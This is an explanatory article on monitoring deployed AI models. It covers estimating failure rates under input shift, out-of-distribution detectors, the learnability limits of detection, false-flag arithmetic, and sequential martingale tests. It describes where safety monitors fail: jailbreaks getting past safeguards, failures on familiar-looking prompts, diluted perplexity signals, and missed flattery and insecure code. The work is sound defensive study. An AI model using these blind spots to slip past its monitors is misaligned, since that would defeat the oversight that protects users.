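# Monitoring deployed AI models: detecting input shift and estimating failure rates from live traffic

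## Failure rates when future inputs are unknown

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves once people are using it. A developer logs some of the model's inputs and outputs, then checks them for failures or for signs that the inputs have changed. The developer decides what counts as a failure, such as a wrong diagnosis, usable instructions for making a poison, or a destructive command run on a company's server. Software engineers monitored live systems like this long before modern AI.

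Developers now commonly test models before release as well. But Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that most of these tests take place in controlled environments that cannot account for real-world dynamics. One difficulty is that a model fails on some inputs far more often than on others, so its overall failure rate depends on which inputs people send, and nobody knows before release what those will be.

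### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the next input is $x$, and $f(x)$ for the probability that the model fails on $x$. Then

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

Together, the probabilities $P(x)$ make up the deployment distribution. The second factor, $f(x)$, is a probability rather than a yes or no because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer many times and then a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call $f(x)$ the elicitation probability of a query in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

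The formula comes from software reliability engineering, where the deployment distribution is called the "operational profile". In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply it to image classifiers and similar models. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, multiply each cell's share of use by the chance of misclassification in that cell, and add up the products.

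Suppose a developer runs the model on a test set and divides the number of failures by the number of inputs. If $Q(x)$ is the probability of drawing $x$ for the test set, the result estimates $\sum_x Q(x)f(x)$. A bigger test set brings the estimate closer to this sum, but it is the wrong sum unless $Q$ equals $P$. Zhao and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy testing assumes this equality, and that it may not hold in practice because people often collect balanced data so that a model will do well in every category.

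Safety tests deliberately use a different input distribution from deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, that evaluators write prompts by hand or pick adversarial ones because those are likely to bring out failures. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it is poorly suited to estimating how common they will be. The same limit applies to more sophisticated methods. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to compute the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that causes one, but the computation still requires a specified input distribution. An appendix warns that the result might be highly uninformative about what happens "in practice".

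### An elevenfold rise with no change to the model

Suppose a model fails on ordinary inputs once in a million and on one rare type of input once in a hundred. The rare type at first makes up one input in a million, but its share later rises to one in a thousand.

| Expected failures per billion inputs | Rare share: 1 in 1,000,000 | Rare share: 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From ordinary inputs | 1,000 | 999 |
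| From the rare type | 10 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,010 | 10,999 |

The failure rate has risen about elevenfold, although the model and 99.9% of its traffic are unchanged. The rare input type used to cause 1% of the failures and now causes 91% of them.

Testing on the original mix would have given almost no warning. A test of a million inputs would include one rare input on average, and 37% of such tests would include none. When a rare input did appear, the model would still handle it correctly 99 times in 100.

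A language model's failure rate can differ by a factor of around ten thousand between two kinds of input. In an experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), another model reworded harmful queries without changing what they asked for, and the rewording alone could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A newly popular phrasing could therefore shift the failure rate even if users kept asking for the same things.

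### Reweighting old test results

If the developer later learns the deployment distribution, the old test results are still useful. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each result by the ratio of the input's deployment probability to its test probability:

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

In the example, each failure on a rare input would count about a thousand times and each failure on an ordinary input very slightly less than once. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this use of the ratio to work by Shimodaira in 2000. The ratio does not require new labels, which are verdicts on whether each output was right or a failure. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that, for medical models, unlabelled inputs from the new setting are enough, provided the link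 between inputs and right answers has not changed.

With rare failures, though, large weights make the estimate very unstable. If a developer reweights a million test inputs from the original mix above, there is about a 99% chance that the test contains no failure on a rare input, and the estimate stays near one in a million. There is about a 1% chance that it contains one such failure, and the estimate jumps to around one in a thousand, some 90 times too high. Over many repetitions the estimates average to the true figure of 11 in a million, but a single test gives one that is far too low or far too high. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to raise the ratio to a power between zero and one. This pulls the weights back toward one and steadies the estimate, but gives up part of the correction. With a power of one half, the rare type's weight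 drops from 1,000 to about 32, and the estimate averages only 1.3 failures in a million.

More data can cure instability. It cannot help when deployment contains inputs that the test distribution lacks altogether. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, work this out in terms of the "support" of a distribution, the set of inputs to which it gives a probability above zero. They prove that reweighting is exact when the original data's support covers that of deployment, and that it comes out too low when it does not. (Their proof assumes that every input carries some loss. If one only counts failures, the estimate is too low whenever the model can fail on the missing inputs.) The shortfall is

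$$\sum_{x:\,Q(x)=0} P(x)\,f(x)$$

which is precisely the failure probability on everything that nobody tested. Had the tests in the example left out the rare type, reweighting would have given one in a million, however many ordinary inputs the developer ran. Fang and colleagues' own repair, designed for training classifiers, treats the missing region separately, using labelled data from the new setting. So the repair needs the very labels that reweighting was supposed to save.

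Long prompts to a language model rarely repeat word for word, so an analyst has to reweight by features that prompts share, such as topic or language. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) show in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that established methods of this kind correct only for the observable part of a shift, so whatever the features leave out can still bias the result.

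### Kinds of shift

A covariate is an input variable. In **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. **Concept shift** is a change in the right answer to a given input, or in the outcome that follows from it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from age. Covariate shift occurs if a hospital starts to admit more young adults. Concept shift occurs if a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, so that the model's old predictions are wrong for the same children.

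A monitor that examines only ages would detect the young adults but miss the microbe, which is the change that matters. The arrival of young adults does no harm because the training data included plenty of them and their risk is easier to predict. A population much older than the one in the training data would also be covariate shift, but it would do harm. The two kinds of shift can also occur together. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives the example of a flu season, which changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms.

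Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms should respond to harm, whatever kind of shift causes it. They define a **harmful shift** as one that raises the failure rate by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. A hospital might set the tolerance at ten percentage points and count a shift as harmful if it lowers the sepsis model's accuracy by more than that. The choice of tolerance matters a great deal for rare failures. The elevenfold rise above adds only ten failures per million inputs, so any tolerance suited to everyday accuracy would class it as harmless.

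### False alarms, missed detections and confidence

A monitor can raise a false alarm, warning of a harmful change that hasn't happened, or make a missed detection, failing to warn of one that has. Making a monitor more sensitive usually reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Which error is worse depends on the failure being monitored. An engineer can investigate a false alarm about a chatbot's tone in an afternoon, but a missed detection could lead to deaths if the chatbot has begun to help people make weapons.

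Designers often limit the probability of a false alarm. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas lets a user choose a maximum probability, say 5%, that the monitor will ever raise a false alarm, however long it runs. If a hundred hospitals each ran such a monitor and none had a harmful shift, on average at most five would ever get a warning. This limit does not restrict how often the monitor misses harmful shifts, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet it.

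A sample can contain fewer failures than usual by chance, so analysts report an upper bound on the failure rate with a confidence level. "At most one in a thousand, with 95% confidence" means that if analysts repeated the procedure on many fresh samples, it would give a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. This guarantee accounts for chance in the sampling but not for a sample drawn from the wrong distribution.

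### Two substitutes for a known distribution

When $P(x)$ is unknown, live traffic can be used in two ways. The first is to detect when inputs leave the region that the developer tested, and to rely on the test results until that happens. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which score single inputs by how unfamiliar they look, and sequential tests, which weigh evidence from the whole stream as it arrives, are steps toward this. The second is to estimate the failure rate directly, without $P(x)$, by sampling traffic and labelling what the model did.

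When the distribution of future inputs is unknown, an alarm can substitute for it only if the absence of an alarm guarantees a low error rate. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) formalizes this requirement for an algorithm that receives labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs, and must either return a classifier or refuse, which serves as the alarm. "Soundness" means that if the algorithm accepts the new inputs, its classifier has, with high probability, a low error rate on them. "Completeness" means that the algorithm accepts with high probability when the input distribution has not changed. Soundness limits missed detections. Completeness limits false alarms only when there is no shift at all, so an algorithm could satisfy both conditions and still raise an alarm at every harmless shift.

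Klivans and colleagues construct efficient algorithms that meet both conditions for some simple classifiers, such as decision trees, when the training data follow a convenient mathematical distribution. For other classes of classifier, they prove that any such algorithm needs a running time exponential in the number of input variables. They also prove that if no classifier of the chosen type fits both the old and the new data well, no algorithm can guarantee low error on the new data, however much computing it uses. Concept shift can create this situation. These results apply to much simpler settings than a language model reading free text, where alarms mostly measure how different the inputs look. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that a greater distance between distributions does not necessarily mean a greater risk of catastrophe, because a change confined to rare, consequential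 cases can matter while overall performance holds steady.

A direct estimate from a random sample of traffic avoids most of these problems. Inputs appear in the sample in proportion to how often they occur in use, so no one has to specify the weights $P(x)$, and the kind of shift doesn't matter. The estimate needs a sample that represents all the traffic, correct labels, and enough inputs to measure the failure rate. The number of inputs is a hard limit for rare failures. Williams and colleagues, who had an unreleased model answer conversations logged from an earlier model, note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

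### The past rate and the future rate

Even a perfect estimate from traffic describes only inputs that have already arrived. Applying it to next month assumes that next month's inputs will be similar, or at least no more dangerous. An average over all past traffic can also hide a change that is under way. If traffic is equal each day, then after 99 days at the example's original rate and one day at the higher rate, the average is only 1.1 failures per million.

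OpenAI's data suggest there is some reason to doubt the assumption. Williams and colleagues tracked categories of misbehaviour across several releases of GPT-5 models and found that rates typically varied more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this variation. But new applications, world events and the seasons also change what people ask, and Williams and colleagues present their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

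*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much a safe record counts after conditions change, using a hypothetical self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter in one city and now faces the summer there. The car and the roads are the same, and only the mix of situations differs. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because adverse situations make up 9% of summer driving against 14% of winter driving. The paper calculates the assessor's confidence that the car fails in at most one summer situation in a thousand, where confidence is the Bayesian probability that the assessor should give to that claim. With 200 failure-free summer situations and no winter record, the confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to about 89.9%, and further winter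 driving adds very little. In this example, 1,000 winter situations raise confidence about as much as roughly 120 summer ones would, even with good reason to think that summer is easier.

A more modest strategy is to make claims only about the near future. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. A new type might make about a thousand test flights before certification, far too few to predict failure-free operation over a lifetime that might include 100 million to a billion flights. Together with other evidence that the software is sound, however, those test flights may support a claim about the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass safely, they become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*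 (2026) reports that researchers have since formalised this "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, tying each stage of deployment to a claim about a limited future period.

The strategy limits exposure while there is little evidence, but every step assumes that the next period will resemble the last. Flying conditions change slowly enough to make this assumption reasonable over six months. But a prompt that defeats a public chatbot's safeguards can spread among users in days, and a safe record from before the prompt appeared provides almost no evidence about how the model responds to it.

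## Flagging individual inputs that look unfamiliar

When an OOD detector flags an input as unlike its reference data, the system can block the response or send the conversation to a reviewer. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarize news articles that receives a cooking recipe. It also cites a less obvious change from earlier work, where a summarizer trained on BBC news was given CNN articles and a common failure was to respond with "All images are copyrighted".

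### Building a detector

The designer first chooses a score, a rule that turns an input into a single number. Here, a higher score means a less familiar input. The designer then scores some reference inputs held back from training and sets a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. If that share is 5%, 500 of 10,000 reference inputs score above the threshold. In use, the detector flags every new input that scores above the threshold.

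Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of reference inputs pass, which means flagging one harmless input in twenty when traffic has not changed. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) observe in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that practitioners often choose thresholds by intuition or by looking at a plot, so they cannot tell how often they will flag normal inputs by mistake. Their software instead computes conformal p-values, which rank each new score among the reference scores (see the next section).

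Researchers mostly report two measures of a detector's quality. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random reference input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. The FPR95 is usually the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of reference inputs. FPR stands for "false positive rate", but a false positive here is an OOD input that the detector misses, not a false alarm.

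### Three kinds of score

**Output uncertainty.** A classifier assigns a probability $p(c\mid x)$ to each category $c$. The simplest score is the probability left over after its top choice:

$$u(x) = 1 - \max_c p(c\mid x)$$

If a cat-versus-dog classifier is 98% sure that a picture shows a dog, the score is 0.02. If it is only 55% sure, the score is 0.45.

**Distance in the model's internal features.** Before a neural network produces an answer, it converts the input into a list of numbers $z$, called features. The designer computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these features over the reference data, then measures how far a new input lies from the mean:

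$$d^2(x) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference features vary little. For classifiers, designers often fit a separate mean to each category and use the distance to the nearest mean.

A text has features for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the usual method averages them before measuring the distance. Hofmann and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose every normal text has two tokens, with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every abnormal text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so the distance cannot separate them.

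**Density.** Some models estimate the probability of the input itself, and the score is then $-\log p(x)$. A language model does this one token at a time. Dividing by the number of tokens $T$, so that long texts don't look strange merely for being long, and taking the exponential gives the perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

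A perplexity of ten means that the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among ten equally likely tokens.

### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither uncertainty nor feature distance measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Uncertainty shows whether a model can decide between the categories it knows, and feature distance shows whether its internal features are unusual. A network trained to separate cars from trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes a truck from a dog.

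Their experiments support this. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training categories with an AUROC of only 0.537. Another small classifier, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

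The problem also affects larger models. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers on three collections of OOD images. With the threshold set to let through 95% of ordinary images, the simple uncertainty score let through 66.5% of the OOD images on average. The score was also high for ordinary images that contained several objects, since more than one label could be right, and it separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on, but its uncertainty scores let through at least 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions and 83–88% of those adapted from a question-answering dataset.

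A better score could fix only some detection errors. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from both ordinary and OOD images, which gave it information that no real detector has. It still made errors on the harder image collections, and measuring distance differently in the same features cannot remove those errors. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average, but those directions differed from one OOD collection to the next, so a designer could not choose them in advance.

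They also tested the main repairs that other researchers had proposed:

- Combining uncertainty with feature distance helped on some collections but brought no consistent gain.
- "Outlier exposure", which trains a model to be uncertain on a set of sample outliers, improved detection of most new categories. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the model should have handled.
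- Bayesian methods try to isolate the uncertainty that comes from having too little training data. That uncertainty shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, however many OOD inputs exist, and detection in their experiment got worse with more data.
- An extra "none of these" category worked only for outliers like those in training. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines that used cups and skyscrapers as its outliers recognized bottles and cans as outliers, but failed on hamsters and mice.
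- Larger models did better. Still, the largest one, pretrained on internet-scale data, let through 45–56% of images in one collection of new categories, depending on the score.

A density model seems closer to the mark, because it estimates the probability of the input directly. But let $\pi$ be the share of traffic that is OOD, and write ID for in-distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an input is OOD:

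$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}$$

A density model fitted to ordinary data estimates only the denominator of the last fraction, so a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which ordinary data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data flags values far from 0 in either direction, for an AUROC of about 0.86. A very poor model, centred far to the left, in effect flags the values furthest to the right, and its AUROC approaches 0.92.

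Some poor results have simpler causes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark included one of the model's training categories among its OOD examples, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper treats this as separate from the problem Li and colleagues describe, which also occurs on clean benchmarks. More accurate models are also not always better detectors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of an image classifier and found that detection performance, averaged over 21 methods, first improved with accuracy and then declined.

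### What the impossibility theorems prove

Existing methods might fail only because nobody has found the right one, so *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any algorithm could succeed. The algorithm trains on labelled examples from the ordinary distribution and none from the out-of-distribution (OOD) one. It must then sort ordinary inputs into their categories and flag the others, without knowing what share of the traffic is OOD. The paper calls detection learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error, at a guaranteed rate as training data increase, for every pair of ordinary and OOD distributions under consideration.

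They first prove that detection is not learnable if any pair of distributions is allowed, except in the trivial case where there is only one possible way to divide inputs into ordinary and OOD. The problem is overlap, where the same input can come from either distribution. In the extreme case, the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is to accept everything if 10% of traffic is OOD and to flag everything if 90% is. The training data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

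A second theorem shows that detection is unlearnable even without overlap, given mild assumptions about the detectors the algorithm can choose from. For any input, some detector must be able to flag it. There must be no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept. The set of detectors must also have a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. Ordinary neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, which is usually enough to make a problem learnable in standard supervised learning.

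Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable. It is learnable when ordinary and OOD data don't overlap, only finitely many inputs are possible, and the set of detectors is rich enough. Prompts of limited length are technically finite in number, but there are so many that this result offers little reassurance. If the number of possible ordinary distributions is finite, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one detector can be close to optimal both on the ordinary data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

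Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the unknown distribution. An algorithm must still eventually succeed, but nobody can say beforehand how much data it will need. Even under this weaker definition, a lack of overlap between the ordinary and OOD distributions does not guarantee learnability, however flexible the detectors. Any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs of distributions, and an algorithm that catches the OOD inputs in all of them must flag too many ordinary inputs. If half the inputs are OOD, every algorithm has some pair on which it is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

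Under a stronger assumption, a detector can avoid ever accepting an OOD input. Suppose the designer knows that every OOD input lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible ordinary input. The detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It mistakenly flags fewer ordinary inputs as training examples cover more of the ordinary region. The table gives the main results, all of which assume that ordinary and OOD inputs don't overlap.

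| Further assumption | Learnable eventually? | Learnable with an amount of data fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known gap between ordinary and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a known maximum width |
| A known limit on how abruptly the ordinary or OOD density changes | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| A convex ordinary region (no holes or dents), in two or more dimensions | No | No |
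| A convex ordinary region and a continuous ordinary distribution | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties like these. That seems plausible for photographs of different objects, but it is harder to defend for prompts, where changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous and some users try to make dangerous requests look ordinary.

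### "In distribution" for a language model

The image classifiers above had a known list of training categories. A large language model has read a great deal of the public internet, and *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this makes it hard to define what data the model has not seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the pretraining distribution as a mixture of many sources:

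$$P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j} \alpha_j P_j$$

A source belongs to the mixture even if its weight $\alpha_j$ is tiny, so almost any readable prompt is in distribution, including many that the model handles badly. The exceptions may be prompts about a new law or programming interface, unusually long documents, or new styles of attack.

Researchers therefore choose a narrower reference. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so that typos would be new to it. Others compare inputs with the task a system is meant to perform, with the data from its later safety training, or with a collection of acceptable prompts. A developer who wants to know whether old test results still apply would naturally use the inputs from those tests. An input can be familiar by one of these standards and unfamiliar by another,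 so each choice gives a different detector.

Detection can work well when the reference is narrow and clear. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the plain average of token features with a learned weighting that can pick out unusual tokens. For a news summarizer, this cut the share of OOD inputs that went undetected from 27.84% with the best earlier method to 4.67%. For a translation model, the method still missed 70.37%.

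Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, make the most optimistic case. They argue that harmful prompts must depart from normal language, so a detector trained only on safe text can catch attacks that nobody has anticipated. Their system learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and checks how a new prompt sits among its nearest neighbours, using three different text encoders. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful text, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts on one hate-speech benchmark and 3.5% on another, against 75.2% and 61.7% for the best competing method. (They use the label FPR95 for these figures too, although here it does mean false alarms.)

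These results may overstate how well the method works. The harmful examples in those two benchmarks are social media posts, while the safe examples are mostly requests to an assistant, so a detector could do well by recognizing the type of text. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer wrongly flagged prompts than traditional methods on a benchmark for overcaution, but their central assumption is doubtful for a dangerous request in plain, polite English.

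*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of failures. Commercial safety classifiers have already been trained on most known failures, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted dataset that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour. They set every threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The classifier caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but on average only 38.8% of the seven new kinds. Adding perplexity and Mahalanobis scores raised this to 45.7%. In some tests, a small classifier with OOD detection matched or beat one twenty times larger without it.

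### Four test inputs

Unfamiliar inputs matter to a developer only as a sign that the model may fail. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors should be judged by how well they catch a model's wrong predictions. Their experiments show that ranking monitors by OOD detection does not identify the best one for catching errors. Four inputs illustrate how detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from catching errors.

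| | Model responds well | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar** | An ordinary conversation translated into Swahili | A CNN article given to the summarizer trained on BBC news |
| **Familiar** | A routine question, answered correctly | A routine question, answered wrongly |

The Swahili conversation is harmless, but a detector that works as designed will flag it. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, adding the Mahalanobis score to the safety classifier raised the share of Swahili conversations flagged from 0% to 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili examples to the reference data lowered that share to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught. This kind of error is therefore easy to fix once a reviewer has noticed it. Until then, the 1% false-flag rate measured on the old traffic can't be used to estimate the rate on the new traffic.

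OOD detectors are designed to catch inputs like the CNN article, but their success varies widely even on these. In the same tests, the two added scores raised detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from 46.3% to 70.0%, but no method caught more than 2% of the answers containing insecure computer code. Perplexity is especially unreliable when only a few tokens are unusual, because the rest of the conversation dilutes their effect.

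Any detector of unfamiliar inputs will let a routine question through, which is right when the model answers correctly but misses the error when it doesn't. The question looks normal, so it gets a low score. To catch the error, the developer would have to lower the threshold so far that the detector flagged most of the traffic. A better measure of unfamiliarity would not help, because the question is familiar.

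Familiar-looking inputs that a model gets wrong are common. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a classifier's training data often contain examples that it misclassifies. A language model's answers also vary randomly, so it may usually answer a familiar question safely but occasionally give a dangerous answer, and a detector that sees only the question can't tell the two apart.

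In the example from the previous section, a perfect detector of the rare input type would have caught only 1% of failures at first, but 91% once that type had spread. OOD detection is therefore much better for finding a new source of failures than for finding failures that were already occurring.

A monitor can catch some failures on familiar-looking prompts by examining the model's response as well. Three of the test sets made by Feng and colleagues pair ordinary prompts with bad responses, and the added scores raised detection of extreme flattery from 49.9% to 59.9%. This works when the bad response itself looks strange, which a wrong drug dose in an otherwise normal answer probably would not. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat each choice of the next token as a classification and adapt OOD scores to detect made-up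 answers. They report strong accuracy on reasoning tasks. Because their method detects failures rather than unfamiliar inputs, it should be judged by whether its scores track errors.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a model's failures and wrongly flags 1% of other inputs, roughly what the classifier of Feng and colleagues achieved on the kinds of failure it had trained on. Suppose also that the model fails once per million inputs and receives a billion inputs.

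| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other inputs | 9,999,990 | 989,999,010 | 999,999,000 |

The 900 real failures are mixed in with about ten million false flags, so only about one flag in 11,000 is correct. A person who spent a minute on each flag would need about 83 years of full-time work. In the same tests, the detection rate for new kinds of failure was 45.7%. At that rate, the monitor would catch about 457 of the thousand failures and raise the same number of false flags as before.

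Most of these flags are false even though the monitor is working properly, because failures are so rare that 1% of the other inputs vastly outnumbers them. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that, in general, controlling errors on each input does not control the share of alarms that are false. For even half the flags to be correct, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million while the monitor still caught 90% of failures. To set such a threshold by ranking new inputs against reference ones, a developer would need at least 1.1 million reference inputs known to be normal.

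Small shifts in traffic can also add many false flags. If 1% of users switched to a language that the monitor flagged as often as the Mahalanobis version flagged Swahili, false flags would nearly double to almost 20 million.

The flags are still useful for narrowing the search. The failure rate among flagged inputs is 90 times the overall rate, and among the others it is only one in ten million. A second check with the same error rates, run only on flagged inputs, would leave 810 failures among 100,000 false flags, and a third would leave 729 among 1,000, few enough for people to review. But this assumes that the checks make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they rely on similar models or training data. They may well all flag the same unusual but harmless prompt, and they may all miss the same familiar-looking failure.

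## Testing whether the stream of inputs has changed

An OOD detector scores each input separately, so it can miss a change that shows only in the traffic as a whole. If mildly unusual prompts grew from 5% of traffic to 15%, for example, no single prompt would be unusual enough to flag, because the reference data contain many similar ones. A sequential test can still detect the change by adding up weak evidence over many inputs.

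### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

A developer could run an ordinary significance test each day to compare that day's inputs with a reference sample. At the usual 5% level, the test gives a false alarm on one in twenty of the days when the inputs haven't changed. If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ days is $1-0.95^n$, which is 51% after two weeks and 99% after three months. Pooling the data doesn't solve the problem, because each new test of the pool is another chance to cross the threshold by luck.

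A stricter threshold for each test reduces false alarms, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that it makes the tests miss some real anomalies. The developer would also have to decide in advance how many tests to run. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% over a year of daily tests, each test would need a significance level of about 0.014%, and the year's tests would use up the full 5%, leaving none for later tests.

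Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, don't require such a schedule. They let a developer check for a change after every input while limiting the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime.

### Turning scores into p-values

The method starts with a strangeness score $v$ for each input, which could be any of the scores in the previous section. It then ranks the newest score among all $N_t$ scores so far, including the reference sample and the new score itself. Prinster and colleagues define the conformal p-value as

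$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i : v_i > v_t\} + u_t\,\#\{i : v_i = v_t\}}{N_t}$$

where $u_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If there are 99 earlier scores and four of them are higher than the new one, the p-value lies between 0.04 and 0.05. A small p-value means a strange input.

The p-values have a known distribution if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. When the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The ranks of earlier scores don't help predict the next rank, so the p-values are also independent. This holds even for a useless score, but the p-values from such a score stay evenly spread after the inputs change.

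Real traffic is rarely exchangeable, even when nothing of interest has changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that data collected over time depend on what came before. A chatbot may get homework questions on weekdays and travel questions at weekends, so a monitor that starts on a Monday could raise an alarm on Saturday. The alarm would be correct, since the inputs did change, but useless. One remedy is to collect inputs in weekly batches and shuffle each batch before testing, though this delays testing by up to a week.

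### Betting against an unchanged stream

The rest of the method treats the p-values as a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each input arrives, bets on where its p-value will fall. A betting function $h(p)$ gives the factor by which the wealth then changes. For the odds to be fair, $h$ can't be negative and must average 1 over evenly spread p-values. Prinster and colleagues use

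$$h_e(p) = 1 + e\,(p - 0.5)$$

With $e=-1$ the bettor gains from small p-values, with $e=1$ from large ones, and with $e=0$ there is no bet. The bettor may choose $e$ from past p-values, or divide the wealth among several choices. After $t$ inputs the wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} h_{e_i}(p_i)$$

This is a test martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its present value as long as the data are exchangeable. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold $c$. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often that happens by chance:

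$$\Pr(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

With $c=100$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This is because fair bets can't make a profit on average. If the chance were 2%, a bettor who started with 1 and stopped on reaching 100 would end up with at least 2 on average.

Suppose the bettor keeps $e=-1$ and every input has a p-value of 0.05. Each input then multiplies the wealth by $1-(0.05-0.5)=1.45$. The wealth is 86 after 12 inputs and 125 after 13, so the thirteenth triggers the alarm. One normal input in twenty is at least this strange, but thirteen in a row would be very unlikely if the traffic had not changed.

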